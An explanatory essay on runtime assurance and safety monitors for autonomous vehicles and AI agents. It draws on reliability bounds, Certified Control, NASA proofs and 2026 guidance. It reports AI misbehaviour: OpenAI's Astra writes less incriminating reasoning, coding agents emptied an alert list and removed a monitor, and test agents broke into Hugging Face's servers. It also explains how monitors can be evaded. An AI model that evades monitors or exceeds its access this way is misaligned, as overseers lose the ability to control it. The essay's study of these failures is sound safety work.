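OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models, in the documentation it published with the model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem, because Astra did worse than Sol at most output lengths.

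OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in text that looks unrelated. It says its main concerns come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do more than what it does in ordinary use.

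OpenAI's other tests indicate that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so the company does not conclude that Astra is more dangerous. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI therefore treats the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It still wants to keep reasoning readable in future models, but it concludes that developers also need ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on its reasoning.

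However, the halved number of flags is hard to interpret. If the monitors relied partly on Astra's reasoning, they could have raised fewer flags because Astra misbehaved less or because it wrote less about its misbehaviour. The tests that examined only Astra's actions are better evidence of whether it misbehaved less, since a less revealing chain of thought cannot improve their results.

The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times. Such a model can do more of its work internally before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, even if it had not made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher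 who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would need broad support, because a company that kept its models' reasoning readable could fall behind competitors that did not.

Monitors differ in how much they depend on readable reasoning. Without it, a monitor that has to work out why a coding agent copied a folder would lose much of its evidence. OpenAI's first-stage detectors examine the model's internal activity and do not need the text, although the investigators at the next stage use it. The gate that enforces the payment cap would work just as well without readable reasoning, because it needs only the payee, the amount and the day's total, and the assistant has to state the first two to make a payment.

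## How far the monitor itself can be trusted

Runtime assurance assumes that engineers can show a system is safe by verifying a simple monitor, even if nobody can verify the complex controller. A daily payment cap shows why this is plausible. An engineer can check every line of a program that adds up the day's payments and enforces the cap, but not the language model that proposes the payments. If the program is correct, the total stays under the cap whatever the model does.

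The claim depends on five assumptions, and flawless monitor code is no help if one of them is false.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the delivery vehicle | How it could fail in the payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's information is correct | Mud on the laser scanner hides the obstacle | The supplier list contains a fraudster's account |
| The invariant is correct | It assumes a dry road | It covers transfers but not card payments |
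| The response comes in time | A check takes a second instead of a tenth | The transfer leaves before the gate has decided |
| The backup works | The emergency brake is worn | The hold on payments needs a server that is down |
| The monitor and the primary controller don't fail together | Both rely on the same camera | Both are copies of the same language model |

### Always invoked, tamper-proof and small

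In 1972, a US Air Force computer security study led by James P. Anderson set out requirements for a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another resource. It must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

In the delivery vehicle, "always invoked" means that every command to the motor, steering and brakes, including those from a remote operator, passes through the monitor. "Tamper-proof" means that an update to the neural network cannot overwrite the monitor's braking limits, and that a crash of the network's software cannot stop the monitor. The stopping-distance test is only a few lines of code, but engineers must also verify the software that measures the distance.

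For the payment assistant, the gate must be the only program that holds the bank password. If the assistant also has a web browser and can log in to the bank's website, it can pay without calling the transfer tool. The assistant must also be unable to edit the cap or the running totals. OpenAI's monitoring fell short on both counts in two cases the company disclosed in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). One agent had the list of people who receive alerts emptied, and another removed a monitor while moving code.

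A monitor that is itself a large language model is too large to verify, so developers can only measure its error rates. Any rule that a short program can check is therefore better left to one.

### Multiplying two small probabilities

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* why the probability that two safety systems, or channels, fail together usually can't be found by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Some demands, or situations in which the system has to act to prevent harm, are harder than others. A demand that defeats one channel is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails independently on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and both fail together on one in 10,000.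 Multiplying the two rates would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem for pairs in which one channel is very simple. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed that it was free of faults, only that it would fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary one is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails. An imperfect channel is one that would fail on at least one possible demand.

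If p_A is the probability that the primary channel fails on a random demand and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof starts from the fact that both channels can fail together only if the primary fails and the simple channel is imperfect, because a perfect one would have acted. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the primary does. Under that assumption, the probability that both channels fail equals the probability that the primary fails and the simple channel is imperfect. These two events are independent once p_A and p_B are known, because whether the simple channel has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, and the primary's failure on a given demand gives no information about it.

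In the vehicle, the primary channel is the neural network, and the simple channel is the monitor together with its sensors and backup controller. If the network fails to brake on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the bound is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

or one failure in a million demands. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three million demands without a failure. Testing the network to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible.

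The 1 percent figure is much harder to support. Nobody can count how often a monitor is imperfect, because each design either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-verified software but say there is no experience in assessing them. A proof of correctness helps, though it shows only that the software meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

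The independence assumption also may not hold for AI agents. A neural network that overlooks a pedestrian does so whether or not the monitor works. But an agent may try many routes, discover that the gate doesn't check card payments, and only then break the rule. The fault in the gate makes a violation more likely, so the two are not independent. In the worst case, the agent exploits any fault that exists, and the probability of failure is 10⁻² rather than 10⁻⁶.

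### Linked doubts and needless stops

Assessors never know the two probabilities exactly, and their uncertainty about one may be linked to their uncertainty about the other. Suppose an assessor isn't sure whether the development team understood the task. If it did, p_A is 0.00002 and p_B is 0.002. If it did not, both are nine times as high. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is 1.64 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the averages gives only 10⁻⁶, which understates the risk because both probabilities are high in the same case.

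Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. The bound becomes approximately

C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common causes. With the vehicle's figures, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the original bound. Reducing the chance of an imperfect monitor from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the total only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Further proofs about the monitor's code would then barely reduce the total, and engineers would do better to look for causes of failure that the two channels share.

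Littlewood and Povyakalo later proposed an alternative rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85 percent confident that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸, however the doubts are linked. There is still up to a 15 percent chance that the true probability is higher, and the rule does not limit how much higher.

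None of these bounds covers needless intervention. A second channel that can stop the system can also stop it without cause, and it has far more opportunities to do so because emergencies are rare. Suppose the vehicle faces one emergency per 1,000 hours, and adding the monitor reduces failures to brake from one in 10 million hours to about one in 90 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance the monitor has a fault that makes it brake hard without cause every 100 hours. The expected rate of needless stops then rises by one per 10,000 hours, so the monitor is worth having only if a missed emergency is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a needless stop. That may be true on a quiet street but not on a motorway, where a needless stop can kill someone.

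### What the two channels may share

Trying to avoid false alarms can itself let a common cause disable both a system and its monitor. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby describe how two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, with whichever the system judged healthier in charge. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and generated a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both pumping computers had failed. This rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since the pumping computers had better data than the simpler device. A wrong criterion for computer health thus disabled both the pumping and the warning.

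Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions taken from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel each tank must hold. A monitor that checks whether each component meets its own requirements would miss a failure caused by those requirements.

Improving a machine-learned controller can make its safety monitor less effective, even if the monitor's code stays the same. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) found this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, which simulated the road testing of a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor. In their simulation, further training could even make the controller's own behaviour safer but the car as a whole less safe.

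A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Before training, the controller makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres, and the monitor catches 80 of them, so 20 lead to crashes. Training removes 60 errors that the monitor would have caught, but introduces five that it cannot detect. The controller now makes 45 errors, of which the monitor catches 20, so crashes rise from 20 to 25.

The bound p_A × p_B still holds after such training, because it already assumes that an imperfect monitor never helps. But the actual risk can still rise towards that bound. The result also qualifies one attraction of runtime assurance, that engineers need not verify the monitor again when someone updates the controller. The proof about the monitor's code stays valid after an update, but any measured share of errors caught applies only to the old controller.

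A monitor can also fail together with the component it checks if both rely on the same inputs. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that is placed next to the component and receives the same inputs. Such a monitor can detect that an image is unfamiliar, but if glare has erased a pedestrian from the image, neither the monitor nor the component has any data on her.

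An AI agent and its monitor may be built on the same model. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside the companies. An agent and a monitor with related models may make the same errors, since a bad justification that gets past one may also get past the other. To measure how often this happens, a developer could compare two monitors, one built on the agent's model and one on another company's, using only cases in which the agent went wrong. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use and can be trusted.

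### Certified Control

For a self-driving car, the part that engineers must trust is hard to keep small because perception is more complicated than braking. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions), but that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be all three. In falling snow, a simple monitor that brakes for a few laser reflections will brake for snowflakes, and one that waits for many reflections may let the car hit a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle needs software too complex to verify.

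The solution relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The primary controller interprets the scene and must give the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient.

To justify driving on through snow, the controller filters out the snowflakes and submits the remaining laser points. Each point shows that the beam travelled freely as far as the point. The monitor checks that

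1. every point lies beyond the stopping distance,
2. the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane, and
3. the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave points out but cannot invent any. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out those points, the pattern has a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate. With gaps of at most 20 centimetres sideways and 30 vertically, no obstacle both wider and taller than this can go undetected within the stopping distance.

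Jackson and colleagues built this for a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear behind the confetti. When the team altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected its certificates. The monitor was 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller's side, including libraries. The team proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check, for up to 100 laser points, that the three conditions imply the safety property.

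The controller no longer has to be trusted, but the sensors, brakes and steering still do. The certificate can also miss real hazards, such as a narrow pole standing between its points, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, because both leave the same hole. The lane's location needs its own certificate, which Jackson and colleagues designed but had not verified. Certified Control also adds a cause of needless stops, because the car stops if the controller fails to produce a valid certificate, even when it has detected a clear road.

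### Proofs about the switch

Even a monitor with perfect code needs the right switching condition. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA study of unmanned aircraft, use a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved once, for any aircraft with a Simplex architecture, that it always stays safe if three conditions hold:

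1. It starts in a safe state, in which either the primary controller may continue or the backup can take over.
2. While the primary controller flies, the aircraft stays safe until the next check, and if that check fails, the backup can still take over.
3. From any state in which the backup takes over, it keeps the aircraft safe.

Engineers then only have to prove that these conditions hold for their own aircraft. The primary controller can remain a black box, as long as its speed stays within known limits.

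One of the three examples is a drone that follows another and must not get too close. During the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that the time between checks must not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its highest to its lowest speed. A drone that slows from 15 to 5 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared would need a check at least every five seconds. Their original design lacked this requirement, and ordinary tests with frequent checks might never have revealed it.

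Another example is an aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. The primary controller may fly the aircraft within an inner circle, and the backup turns it back towards the centre if it enters the surrounding ring. The ring is wide enough if its width is the distance flown between two checks plus twice the largest turning radius. With 30 metres between checks and a radius of 100 metres, that is 230 metres. But the equations leave out height and wind. In a wind of 10 metres per second, an aircraft that takes 15 seconds to turn drifts 150 metres, which could carry it out of the airspace even though the proof is correct.

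Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system. For practical guidance, they point to a 2023 NASA memorandum and to ASTM F3269-21, a standard practice intended to help engineers use runtime assurance to safely limit the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

### Injected faults and replayed incidents

Tests can reveal mistakes in a proof's assumptions. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults and observe whether the monitor detects them, how long detection takes and what state the system ends up in. They can freeze the vehicle's distance reading, delay its brake signal, or make the bank's connection fail just as the assistant sends a payment. Jackson and colleagues injected a fault by altering their controller to ignore the cables.

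If the monitor catches all of 300 injected faults, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of faults like these. The estimate does not cover other kinds of fault, which may be harder to detect. A frozen reading is easy to inject and detect, for example, but a real sensor may instead drift by a few centimetres a day.

The choice of test cases matters just as much for monitors of AI agents. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2 to 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. If a developer reported only the lower figure, it would be accurate for that test but little evidence of how the monitor performs in use.

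Replaying logged incidents tests the monitor on real sensor noise and real sequences of events instead of artificial faults. After each change to the monitor, engineers can rerun every stored incident to see whether it now misses any it used to catch. But stored incidents contain the mistakes of past controllers. If further training has replaced those mistakes with others, as in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the monitor can score as well as before on the replay while catching fewer of the updated controller's errors. Engineers therefore also need fresh tests with the updated controller.

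In a publication by the US standards agency NIST, Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) describe validated methods for monitoring AI systems already in use as still "nascent".

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable AI agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents. The agencies advise developers to "test and red-team" their control measures before deploying them, which means having testers try to defeat them. The testers should include people and AI systems, but developers should use AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. In July, agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's servers, which shows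 why this limit is needed.

The agencies also advise developers to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is a stricter assumption than random failure, and it fits the agent that looks for a gap in the payment gate. A test of that gate should therefore include forbidden transfers, and it should also let an agent search for other ways to pay in a copy of the system with no real money.

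A separate practice covers validating and securing the monitors themselves. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting the agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. For the payment assistant, this would mean stopping all transfers when the gate goes offline, then checking that the repaired gate refuses a test payment above the cap before transfers resume.
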